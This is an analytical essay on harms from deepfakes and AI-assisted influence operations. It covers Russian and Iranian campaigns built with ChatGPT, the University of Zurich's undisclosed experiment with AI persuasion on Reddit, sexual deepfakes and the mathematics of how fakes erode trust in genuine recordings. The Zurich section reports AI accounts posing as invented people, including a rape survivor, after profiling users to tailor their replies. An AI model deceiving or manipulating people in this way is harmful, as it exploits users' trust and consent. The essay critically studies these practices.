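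A fact-checker who takes such a request seriously can spend hours on a video that almost nobody has seen. If she then publishes a correction, her readers learn about the video and that fakes are circulating under the names of real broadcasters. The operators have tricked her about who sent the email, but these effects don't depend on anyone believing the video. The emails and the wasted hours are well documented. It is much less clear whether the corrections made readers more suspicious of genuine broadcasts, and they may simply have made readers better informed.

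Ignoring the campaign would be risky too. In February 2025, well after researchers had exposed the campaign, a fake video styled as a report from the entertainment channel E! News claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine. Researchers linked the video to the campaign. Elon Musk shared it with his large following on X, and E! News said it wasn't genuine. Any harm came mainly from ordinary deception, so a prompt correction was the obvious remedy.

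Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, cloned the websites of real news organisations, including the *Washington Post* and Fox News, and filled the copies with pro-Russian stories. Meta announced in 2022 that it had removed accounts promoting similar sites, and in 2024 the US Department of Justice published an affidavit with screenshots of the clones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the sites often failed to attract real readers beyond existing pro-Kremlin communities.

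In 2024 someone leaked internal papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that helped run Doppelgänger, to European journalists. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (*Foreign Affairs*), the disinformation scholar Thomas Rid described how the agency collected Western news coverage and official statements about its campaign and counted them as signs of success. Rid argued that anxious Western coverage had given Doppelgänger its biggest boost.

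The papers are good evidence of what the agency told its funders, but they don't show that the coverage changed how Western readers thought. If the coverage helped the agency win its next contract, it helped pay for more fakes, even if every reader responded sensibly. It is hard to know how much difference the coverage made, because without it the agency could have relied more on its other figures, such as the nearly 34 million comments it claimed to have posted in the first four months of 2024.

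### False stories that drew official denials

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had more success. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a fake persona the operators apparently used to control a research organisation in Latin America. They also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers addressed them and officials denied them.

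The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), the operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them.

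OpenAI could read some of the operators' internal reports because the operators had used ChatGPT to write them. Investigators rarely get this kind of access, but the reports aren't reliable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for unrelated events. The press stories are therefore much better evidence than the claim that schools obeyed the emails. Even allowing for the boasting, OpenAI rated the campaign's spread five out of six, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted.

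An official denial is a burden we can document. The institution has to spend time on a story it had nothing to do with and repeat the story to people who may have missed it. This resembles the forced denial Rini and Cohen describe, although here the officials had reason to think people believed the fake. Most of the harm in Dark Clark probably came from deception, and the denials limited it.

Exposure may have hurt the campaign's own employees. The research organisation, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its local staff apparently worked in good faith, without knowing who was paying them. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center, many of which contained original research. Since October 2026, anyone who looks up those researchers may learn that they worked for a Russian front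 before learning that they didn't know it was one. No one is reported to have lost work because of this, but the risk is clear.

The Iranian campaign behind the persona Ervin B. Hoskins, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", had mixed results. Its operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but few people liked, viewed or answered them. Its articles did better, and one of the outlets that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Hoskins claimed to be American, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots in which X's account information connected him to a "West Asia android app" and Instagram's placed him in Iran.

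After the story broke, NPR asked the outlets for an explanation. Daily Kos replied that one of the personas had posted in its community section, which is separate from its staff reports and which staff don't review before publication. That is a reasonable answer, but it may not help the section's real contributors, because the lack of review doesn't show that they are real.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

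From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether a language model could change people's minds in a real online discussion. They ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI once used for its persuasion tests, and posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model had written them. In some comments, the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the reply could be more personal.

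ChangeMyView users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, so the researchers used deltas to measure success. In a draft paper, they reported that their comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that users had never raised concerns that AI might be behind the accounts. Unlike the Telegram channels, the forum didn't detect the campaign. The researchers told the moderators about it after collecting their data, and the moderators told the users on 26 April 2025.

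Many users were furious and said that the researchers had experimented on them without consent. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university's ethics committee had already given the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers defended the study as a way to understand a serious risk and said that they had reviewed each comment for harm before posting it. They nevertheless decided not to publish.

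Until the moderators disclosed the experiment on 26 April, its effects came from deception, and a test of persuasiveness would have captured much of them. The disclosure made people angry. Someone who had confided in a supposed rape survivor now knew that she had been talking to software, and she might reasonably hesitate to confide in the next person who claimed to be a survivor. The moderators aren't to blame for this, because the wrong was already done. Kirkpatrick's case of a man who makes a deepfake that its target can never discover suggests that keeping the experiment secret wouldn't have made it harmless.

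We can document the anger and the complaints, but nobody seems to have measured how much users trusted each other before and after the announcement, so it is harder to say how far trust fell. One consequence reached people who had never visited the forum. In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would work with outside companies to check that users were human. Huffman also cited new regulations, so the experiment was at most part of the reason. But anonymity is a large part of Reddit's appeal, and even a light check burdens genuine users because of what fake ones did.

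### Whether publicity helps the campaign

Gleicher and Rid both think that alarmed coverage can itself achieve what a campaign set out to do. Alternatively, detection may mostly limit the damage, and operators may boast to their superiors regardless of what newspapers print.

There is plenty of evidence that people who run influence campaigns boast about their results. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their bosses. A campaign manager who is paid for results that are almost impossible to measure will usually claim success. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, describes Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian operative who claimed to have worked on presidential elections across Latin America. He measured his success partly by how quickly other people spread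 his rumours, which is weak evidence of how anyone voted.

If the sponsor believes these reports, the campaign has deceived him too. He may waste money on posts that nobody reads, which might be good for everyone else. But he may also pay for more posts, which fact-checkers and channel administrators then have to deal with.

There is fairly concrete evidence that detection limits damage. Facebook removed networks before they had built much of an audience, and administrators cleared bots out of Telegram channels. Publicity can also alert victims who have no other way to find out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a supposed think tank in Israel called the International Burke Institute. One author listed on the institute's website learned that it was using her name only when Fortune (2026) contacted her for comment. The institute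 rejected the idea that it wasn't a legitimate think tank, so exposure doesn't always settle the matter.

Staying silent about a campaign also has risks. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Bond (2024) that AI hadn't solved operators' main problem, which was getting their content in front of people in a credible way. But he added that operations which had failed for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". OpenAI's record since then fits his first point. The company has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Warning editors may therefore do more good than warning everybody.

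The case against publicity relies more on inference. Dina could plausibly overreact to a headline, and experiments on general warnings provide some evidence about whether people like her do, but they don't measure what happened after a particular campaign was exposed. Wanless argues that assessing an influence campaign requires a baseline, a reason to connect the campaign with a specific change, and a way to track that change in the audience. Claims that publicity damaged public trust should meet the same standard, and in these cases they don't.

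A news story about an influence campaign can reach far more people than the campaign did, so even a slight increase in distrust per reader could outweigh the original damage. If 500 people saw some fake posts and 500,000 read about them, the total harm would be equal if the average reader were harmed a thousandth as much as the average viewer of the posts. But those readers may also become harder to fool, and nobody knows which effect is larger. On present evidence, it makes more sense to change how investigators publicise campaigns than to ask them to stop publicising them.

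### How investigators avoid advertising a campaign

The easiest precaution is to report how small a campaign was. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a central X account in the Stop News operation had 172 followers and that the account's most successful post had four retweets. It also reported that views of the campaign's AI newsreader videos ranged from 87 to 63,300. Investigators often add a rating on the Breakout Scale so that readers can compare campaigns.

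OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a Chinese campaign against American data centers. Many Americans oppose data centers for their own reasons, and news of Chinese bots could have given supporters of data centers an excuse to dismiss them. As CyberScoop pointed out, OpenAI was not neutral, because it wants to build data centers itself. But the company didn't claim that the campaign had caused the opposition, and it gave the activity its two lowest ratings for spread. At least some journalists passed this on, including PC Gamer, which reported that the campaign had achieved "basically nothing".

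Investigators can also avoid sending traffic to the fakes. In its account of the 2018 midterms, Facebook put brackets in the address of the Russian website so readers couldn't click on it. Graphika blacks out parts of its screenshots. OpenAI didn't name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, although reporters soon identified some of them. OpenAI also shared information about both of its October cases with the relevant authorities, who can act on details that the public doesn't need.

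Researchers have given influence campaigns names such as Spamouflage, Bad Grammar and Falsos Amigos. A name like Bad Grammar may make a campaign a little less frightening, but a memorable name also makes a better headline, and an operator might be pleased to have one.

*The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), by the media scholar Whitney Phillips, advises journalists to wait until a story has spread beyond the community where it began, because earlier coverage could create the audience that the manipulators wanted. This is sensible advice for a reporter who finds an obscure fake, but it is less useful to a platform that has just deleted a network of accounts, since users may be more suspicious if they later discover that the platform kept quiet. The platform could publish the details where researchers will find them and issue press releases only for campaigns that have reached the public.

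When a campaign makes the news, the headline matters because many people read only that. The newspaper in Marsh's town could have written "Forum removes 25 fake accounts out of 1,000". Fewer people might have clicked on it, but Dina would have had a much better idea of how many accounts on the forum belonged to real neighbours.

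## Ridicule, humiliation and outrage over content known to be fake

News about bots made Dina doubt her neighbours, while Owen's post about the fake bribe hurt Marsh herself. The teenagers who waved envelopes at her may not have cared whether she had really taken a bribe, because they could find the joke funny either way.

Something similar happened to Helen Blackburn, the mayor of Bundaberg in Queensland, Australia. After she announced her council's budget in 2026, somebody made a parody series about her in the style of *South Park*. Woods's *Women for Election survey reveals nine out of ten female politicians* describes a two-month harassment campaign against her that used AI-generated fakes on several platforms. One fake featured the Grim Reaper. One commenter hoped Blackburn would die of a heart attack, and another wrote that two bullets would sort it out. "It's designed to degrade me",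 Blackburn said in Michael West Media's *Female politicians facing 'deadly trajectory' of abuse*.

Nobody could mistake a cartoon for a recording of the mayor. Some commenters probably hated Blackburn already and might have threatened her anyway, but the fakes gave them a place to gather and a joke to build on without having to fool anyone.

### Sexual deepfakes

Telling viewers that a sexual deepfake is fake often doesn't help the woman it depicts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that identifying intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. For example, she may still have to sit in meetings with a colleague who has watched the clip, even if he knows it is fake.

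People who make pornographic deepfakes increasingly target women who aren't famous, often at their own school or workplace, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The deepfakes often come with details that identify the victim, which exposes her to stalking and harassment as well as humiliation among people she knows.

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes Riya, a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi who was active in several voluntary organisations. Other students circulated sexually explicit images manipulated to show her face, which soon reached her friends and relatives. People pressed her to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Some of them may have believed the images were real, while others may have known they were fake and cared only that everyone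 was talking about them.

Riya considered going to the police but feared that a complaint would attract the media and make things worse. Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Fact check*, report that Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, spoke publicly in May 2026 about a sexualised fake of her that had gone viral. Meloni's fake was already well known and she could get a denial widely reported, whereas publicity about Riya's complaint would have told strangers about images they had never heard of.

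Researchers often classify this kind of abuse as deception. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI. The largest group of posts in their category for misleading content and deception was about deepfake abuse, mostly sexual images made without consent. A clear label would solve most of the problem if the harm came from misleading people, but it wouldn't have given Riya her positions back if people cared mainly about the gossip.

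Some assessments of harm leave out ridicule. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 suspected AI fakes that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated. Under their model, a fake can do specific harm only if enough people believe it and could act on that belief. They set aside 24 of the 112 because too few people believed them. This rule is sensible for a false story about a new £50 airport entry fee, but it would also set aside the parody of Blackburn. The 24 fakes may well have been harmless anyway, and the sample contained no faked sexual content.

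### Saying less, or leaving public life

For *Tipping Point*, the largest recent survey of women in public life, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries, including journalists, activists and writers, for UN Women. Six per cent had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images, and 12% said someone had shared personal images of them without consent. Because of online violence, 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% did so at work. About a quarter had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to this violence.

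The figures on self-censorship cover every kind of online violence, including threats and insults that have nothing to do with AI. Only about 40 of the women had been targeted with deepfakes, so a separate figure for them would be very uncertain. Among women journalists, self-censorship on social media rose from 30% in a 2020 survey to 45% in 2025. Deepfakes became much easier to make over that period, but a lot else changed, and the two surveys had different respondents.

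Smaller studies have had similar findings. Some of the 23 British politicians interviewed for Ofcom's *Experiences of online hate and abuse among women in politics* (2025) said that online abuse had been a factor in their own withdrawal from political life or that of women they knew. *A Threat to Gender Equity and Democratic Representation*, by the Australian organisation Women for Election, reports a survey of 110 women who held or were seeking public office. Almost nine in ten had experienced online abuse, and many reported changing their behaviour or limiting their public engagement.

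In *Are Online Trolls Taking a Toll on Women's Political Representation*, Jarman (2026) examined four election cycles and found no evidence that women were leaving politics because of online abuse, although they faced more severe abuse than men did. She thinks the abuse may instead discourage women from running in the first place.

These findings are compatible. Abuse can contribute to a few resignations without visibly changing the overall rate, and a politician who stays in office but stops posting won't appear in figures on departures. People deterred by abuse from standing for election are even harder to count. There is fairly good evidence that abuse makes women say less, but the evidence on whether it drives them out of office is weak, and the evidence on how much of either effect is due to deepfakes is even weaker.

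### Thinking worse of someone because of a fake

A fake can also damage someone's reputation among people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with a story very like Marsh's. In their first experiment, 75 Americans were warned that they were about to see a deepfake, then watched a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group of 100 saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

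Of the 75 people who received the warning, 52 agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them (54%) still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 12% of the control group. In a second experiment, the figures were 45% and 10%. In a third, a fake video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger, and half of the people who knew it was fake still thought she had eaten one.

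This is some of the direct evidence that Harris found lacking, but it has two weaknesses. Clark and Lewandowsky counted people who answered only "maybe" along with those who were certain. Somebody who thought the video was maybe fake and Carter maybe guilty would count as influenced by a known fake, although those two views are compatible. The participants also had to judge a fictional man on almost no other evidence, and some may have treated the video as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out an effect of how they framed the task.

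Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a 2021 experiment in which Michael Hameleers and three colleagues showed deepfakes of real politicians to some of more than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands. Some of the Americans saw a fake Nancy Pelosi sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Some of the Dutch participants saw a fake Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, give an anti-immigrant speech.

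On average, participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine videos, but their opinions of the politicians still fell. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politicians. A fact-check made the fakes even less believable but didn't restore participants' opinions. Seeing the video twice made Americans think even worse of Pelosi, though it didn't make them more likely to believe it. Most of the drop in opinion had faded by the end of the week.

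Absurd fakes may do more damage than plausible ones. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries. Participants found a deepfake with plausible content much more credible than ones with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more to undermine the politician. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) criticises earlier research for often measuring deception by credibility alone and overlooking changes in attitude.

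Timing matters too. A test that asks people about the politician only once, immediately after the video, will miss how quickly the effect fades.

### Reposting a fake to condemn it

Suppose one of Marsh's friends sees Owen's post, is disgusted, and reposts the video with the words "This is fake and vile". The friend's followers know the video is fake, but many are seeing it for the first time.

The software that ranks posts may treat her repost as a reason to show the video to others. In a hypothetical system, a post gets one point for a like, five for a comment and ten for a repost. Marsh's announcement about library opening hours gets 100 likes, five comments and two reposts, for 145 points. The fake gets 20 likes, 60 comments and 30 reposts, for 620 points. The fake ranks far higher even if every comment and repost condemns it, because the formula counts responses regardless of what people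 wrote. Real ranking systems are more complicated and may reduce a post's reach when users hide or report it, but people arguing about a video often do neither.

Critics can enlarge a fake's audience considerably. Suppose 1,000 people see the fake at first, 2% of viewers repost it because they enjoy it, and each repost brings 15 new viewers who behave the same way. The first 1,000 viewers bring in 300 more, who bring in 90, and so on, for a total of about 1,430. If another 3% of viewers repost it in disgust, each 1,000 viewers bring in 750 more, and the total rises to 4,000. In practice the town would start to run out of new viewers, and critics' followers might react differently from Owen's.

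A larger audience isn't always worse for Marsh, since some of the extra viewers might write to support her. With a sexual deepfake, though, each additional viewer usually adds to the humiliation, regardless of the caption. Marsh's friend could have objected to the video without attaching it.

There is some evidence that people engage with fakes they don't believe. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which labeling content as AI-generated reduced belief in it but had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it. That study asked about intentions, and engagement can mean a laugh, an insult or a compliment.

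Openly synthetic content can become prominent. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found an Instagram clip in the top 30 results for #trump that was presented as satire and tagged #ai in its description. The most viewed item that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined, with more than 11 million views on X, was an AI-generated image of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey. Neither figure shows how much of the sharing was hostile. To measure that, researchers would have to read what people wrote when they reposted a fake, then count the new viewers each repost brought.

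### Trump's video of the "No Kings" protests

On 18 October 2025, millions of Americans attended "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump. That day Trump posted an obviously fake, AI-generated video on his platform, Truth Social, in which he flies a fighter jet and dumps sewage on protesters.

The video quickly spread beyond Truth Social. Major news outlets reported on it, and 404 Media's *News Outlets Won't Describe Trump's AI Video For What It Is* mocked them for writing about "brown liquid". That article included a screenshot from X. Journalists had good reason to report that a president had posted the video, but their coverage also showed or described it to people who didn't follow him.

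YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* reports that 36% of Americans said they had already seen the video. If the sample was representative, that is more than 90 million adults, though some may have been remembering a still from the news. After YouGov showed them the video, 70% disapproved. According to The Hill's *Most Americans share negative view of Trump AI posts*, 20% approved and 10% weren't sure.

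Trump seems to have wanted to mock the protesters, but outrage could have served him too. *Distracting from the Epstein files?* (2025) lists an earlier AI video he posted, of Barack Obama being arrested, among the posts that news outlets described as attempts to divert attention from the Epstein scandal. If he wanted a diversion, angry viewers were as useful to him as amused ones. However, the diversion claim is the outlets' interpretation, and it concerns the earlier video.

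The poll shows wide exposure to the video and broad disapproval of it. It doesn't identify who reposted the video or whether they were praising or condemning it, and many of the people who disapproved probably disliked Trump already. It is unclear whether the video discouraged anyone from protesting or drew attention away from what the protesters were saying. The poll also can't show whether a president's fantasy about covering his opponents in sewage affected how Americans treat each other.

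### Fakes that embarrass their own side

People can also deride whoever made or shared a fake, and sometimes the good cause that person was trying to help. Suppose a developer in Marsh's town really is building houses on land that floods. A resident who opposes the plan posts an AI-generated picture of the primary school under water, and the local paper exposes it. At the next council meeting, the developer holds up the picture and says that the campaign is based on fakes. Some councillors may then be less willing to look at the genuine flood records.

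This happens only if people treat one resident's picture as typical of the whole campaign and then discount evidence unrelated to the picture. They are more likely to see the picture as typical if a leader of the campaign shared it, and less likely if the organisers quickly disowned it.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a case from the war in Sudan that shows how anger at someone who shares a fake recording can spread to people who had nothing to do with it. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared a recording in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly told soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. Of about a hundred of the most-liked comments, 37% expressed distrust of the source. One accused Gould and his "fellow Jewish media friends" of supporting the crimes of the RSF,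 the paramilitary force fighting the army.

Civilians who report real abuses by the army could also suffer if people remember the fake and dismiss their accounts. The comments can't establish whether that happened, because they come only from people who chose to reply to one post. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues mention another possible example, in which a retired US general shared an AI-altered image of the shooting of Alex Pretti in the United States. People who wanted the shooting taken seriously had reason to worry about such an image. But no one seems to have good measurements of whether support for the cause fell in either case. An experiment could test this fairly easily by showing people genuine evidence for a campaign and telling only some of them that one of its supporters had used a fake.

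### Whether mockery is a good sign

Mocking comments are sometimes reassuring, since people who laugh at a fake presumably haven't fallen for it. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a crude deepfake showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Zelensky dismissed it as a "childish provocation". Ridicule of this kind makes the fake's maker look foolish and warns other viewers. Ridicule of politicians is also a normal part of democracy, and a ban on every unflattering fake would block satire such as jokes about a mayor's budget.

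But hostile comments are poor evidence that people have recognised a fake. In the Sudanese case, only about 10% of the comments mentioned AI. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and rejected only Gould's account of what it meant. Counting every hostile reply as a successful detection would have greatly overestimated how many people knew the recording was fake.

The Pelosi and Buma experiment suggests that even people who recognise a fake may think less of the person in it. That effect faded within a week, which is the best evidence that the damage is usually minor. However, participants saw the video only once or twice, whereas the harassment of Blackburn went on for two months. Death threats also do harm, even if voters' opinions of her soon recover.

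Whether people are laughing at the fake or at the person in it matters a great deal. A comment like "Look at the thumb" helps Marsh because it directs attention to the forgery, but a joke about the envelope doesn't help her, even if the person making it has also noticed the thumb. Researchers could code comments for this difference, but they would still be studying only people who commented, usually within hours. To find out whether the ridicule had a lasting effect, they would have to ask Marsh's neighbours about her a month later, and ask Marsh whether she still goes to the supermarket.

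## How fakes reduce trust in genuine content

Everyone who recognised that the video of Marsh was fake learned that somebody could make a councillor appear to take a bribe. Lena now disregards every clip of a local politician, including the genuine recording of Pike. How much she should have doubted that recording depends on how common fakes are, how well anyone can check for them, and what else she knows about it.

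### The probability that a recording is genuine

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for this. They imagine a voter who sees a political recording that has passed a detector, meaning software that tries to flag synthetic recordings. Some genuine recordings also carry provenance data, which is signed information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. For a recording that has no provenance data but passes the detector, the probability that it is genuine is

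*(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]*

where *p* is the share of recordings that are synthetic, *s* is the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches, *f* is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, and *c* is the share of genuine recordings with provenance data.

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 recordings are synthetic and none of the genuine ones has provenance data. A detector catches 70% of the synthetic recordings and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It lets through 90 synthetic recordings and 665 genuine ones, so 88% of the recordings that pass are genuine. If only 100 of the 1,000 were synthetic, 97% of the recordings that pass would be genuine.

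So even when fakes are common and the detector is mediocre, Lena should usually believe a recording that passes. Ignoring all recordings would be far too cautious. But 88% may be too low for a serious decision. If she would call on Pike to resign only when she was at least 95% sure, she would do it at 97% but not at 88%. A small loss of credibility can change the decision of someone near their threshold without affecting other people's decisions.

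Now suppose that 90% of the genuine recordings carry provenance data that forgers can't copy. Voters can be sure that 630 of the 700 genuine recordings are real. Of the other 70, about 67 pass the detector, along with the same 90 fakes as before. Only 42% of the recordings that pass without provenance data are now genuine, so adding the data to most genuine recordings has made the rest much less credible.

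The table gives the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine, using each of two detectors. The weaker detector catches 70% of fakes and the stronger one catches 90%. Both wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings.

| Genuine recordings with provenance data | 10% synthetic, weaker detector | 10% synthetic, stronger detector | 30% synthetic, weaker detector | 30% synthetic, stronger detector |
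|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| Half | 93% | 98% | 79% | 92% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 42% | 69% |

Darapaneni and colleagues think this is how provenance data should work, because it gives anyone who wants to be believed a reason to sign. Voters are better off overall, since they can be sure of 630 recordings instead of none. People who can't sign or don't dare to are worse off. Whoever recorded Pike may have used an old phone or sent the file through an app that strips such data. They may also have left the signature off on purpose, because it can identify them.

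Lena would usually have more evidence than the formula includes. Suppose someone who was in the room confirms the recording of Pike, and such confirmation is five times as likely if the recording is genuine as if it is fake. The probability that the recording is genuine then rises from 42% to 79%.

She could also be wrong about how common fakes are. If she uses the weaker detector, has no provenance data, and thinks half of recordings are synthetic when only 10% are, she will put the probability that the recording is genuine at 76% instead of 97%. Her doubt is about seven times as large as it should be, although nobody has made any more fakes. An operator who exaggerates the size of his campaign could cause this mistake, and so could a careless headline.

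### Genuine recordings that fail the check

The formula covers only recordings that pass the detector. Genuine recordings that fail may lose more trust, because the detector has classified them as fake.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares people with publicly available AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detected every AI-generated portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. If a newspaper used it to screen 1,000 portraits, 100 of them AI-generated, the model would flag all 100 and about 204 real ones, so two thirds of the flagged portraits would be real. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leaned slightly towards labelling pictures real, so a reader who checks the same photograph with two chatbots could easily get different answers.

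Errors are also more likely for some genuine recordings than for others. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that detectors tend to flag compressed or badly lit footage, the kind a phone records at a political rally. Human viewers may have similar trouble. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) explains that distortions can make a video harder to take in, because they clash with how viewers expect a recording to look and sound, and that this difficulty can affect whether people trust what they see. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people were somewhat or very certain of 51.8% of their answers about original images, 38.3% of those about images that had been sent online, and 22.7% of those about images that had been re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen.

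This is a problem for secret recordings of wrongdoing. The recording of Pike is probably muffled, and it may have passed through a dozen phones before Lena heard it. His official videos have good lighting and a decent microphone, so software and listeners would more easily recognize them as genuine.

### Telling justified caution from indiscriminate doubt

If Lena becomes more suspicious, she will probably reject more genuine clips as well as more fakes. We need to know both rejection rates to tell whether she has become better at distinguishing fake clips from genuine ones or only readier to call clips fake. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure these two changes separately in many kinds of yes-or-no judgement.

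In an invented example, viewers at first flag 70% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips. After months of news about deepfakes, they flag 85% of fakes and 25% of genuine clips. Their discrimination, written *d′*, is

*d′ = z(share of fakes flagged) − z(share of genuine clips flagged)*

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. At first *d′* is 0.524 − (−1.282), or 1.81. Afterwards it is 1.036 − (−0.674), or 1.71. Viewers are no better at telling fakes from genuine clips, and perhaps slightly worse, but they wrongly reject two and a half times as many genuine clips.

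The change is in their *criterion*, the point at which they are willing to call something fake. The criterion is the average of the two *z* values with the sign reversed, and here it moves from 0.38 to −0.18. A negative value means someone leans towards calling things fake.

If viewers' detection of fakes rose from 70% to 85% while their acceptance of genuine clips fell from 90% to 75%, a study using only fakes would show an improvement. A study with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips would show no change, because viewers would judge 80% of clips correctly both times. Neither study would resemble an ordinary feed, where most clips are probably genuine. In a feed of 1,000 clips with 100 fakes, viewers would at first miss 30 fakes and reject 90 genuine clips. Later they would miss 15 fakes and reject 225 genuine clips, so their total errors would double from 120 to 240.

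They believe 15 fewer fakes but reject 135 more genuine clips. That is worthwhile only if believing a fake is, on average, more than nine times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip. If half the clips were fake, the same increase in suspicion would lead them to believe 75 fewer fakes and reject 75 more genuine clips, which would be worthwhile whenever believing a fake was the worse error. Whether extra suspicion is justified therefore depends heavily on the share of clips that are fake.

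### How suspicious people are in tests

People who take detection tests often lean towards judging content to be genuine. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, participants correctly identified about 80% of real images, but only 58% of AI-generated images of everyday life and 40% of those showing more unusual scenes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study from 2024 in which participants tended to rate AI-generated images, audio and text as human-made. Young adults who judged portraits showed almost no bias either way, correctly identifying 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of AI-generated ones.

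These people knew that some items in the test were fake. Someone scrolling through a feed has less reason to consider that possibility and is probably even more accepting.

People can barely tell real images from AI-generated ones when the material is hard. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users took an online test and got 54% right, when guessing would have given 50%. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared people who have an exceptional memory for faces with ordinary participants. The ordinary participants flagged only about 30% of synthetic faces, and their *d′* was about −0.5, which means that on the whole they flagged real faces as synthetic more often than they flagged synthetic ones.

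Telling people to be more suspicious won't help much if they can't tell fakes from genuine content (a *d′* of zero). If they flag ten more of every hundred fakes, they will also flag ten more of every hundred genuine items. They need a better way to tell the two apart, or a source they can rely on.

People can get better at spotting AI-generated images without becoming more suspicious of real ones, at least for some images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, giving participants a few examples to learn from raised the share of AI-generated images they caught from 42.1% to 55.9%, and their accuracy on real images from 77.5% to 81.9%. Those averages imply that *d′*, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, nearly doubled from about 0.56 to 1.06. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and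 Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing their trust in real images.

The examples used to teach people to spot fakes probably affect how much they trust real images. If a lesson shows only fakes with visible flaws, people could start to suspect real photographs with similar flaws. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the trainers included real photographs with flaws such as compression and uneven focus so that analysts wouldn't conclude that every odd-looking picture was fake.

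### Experiments on exposure to fakes

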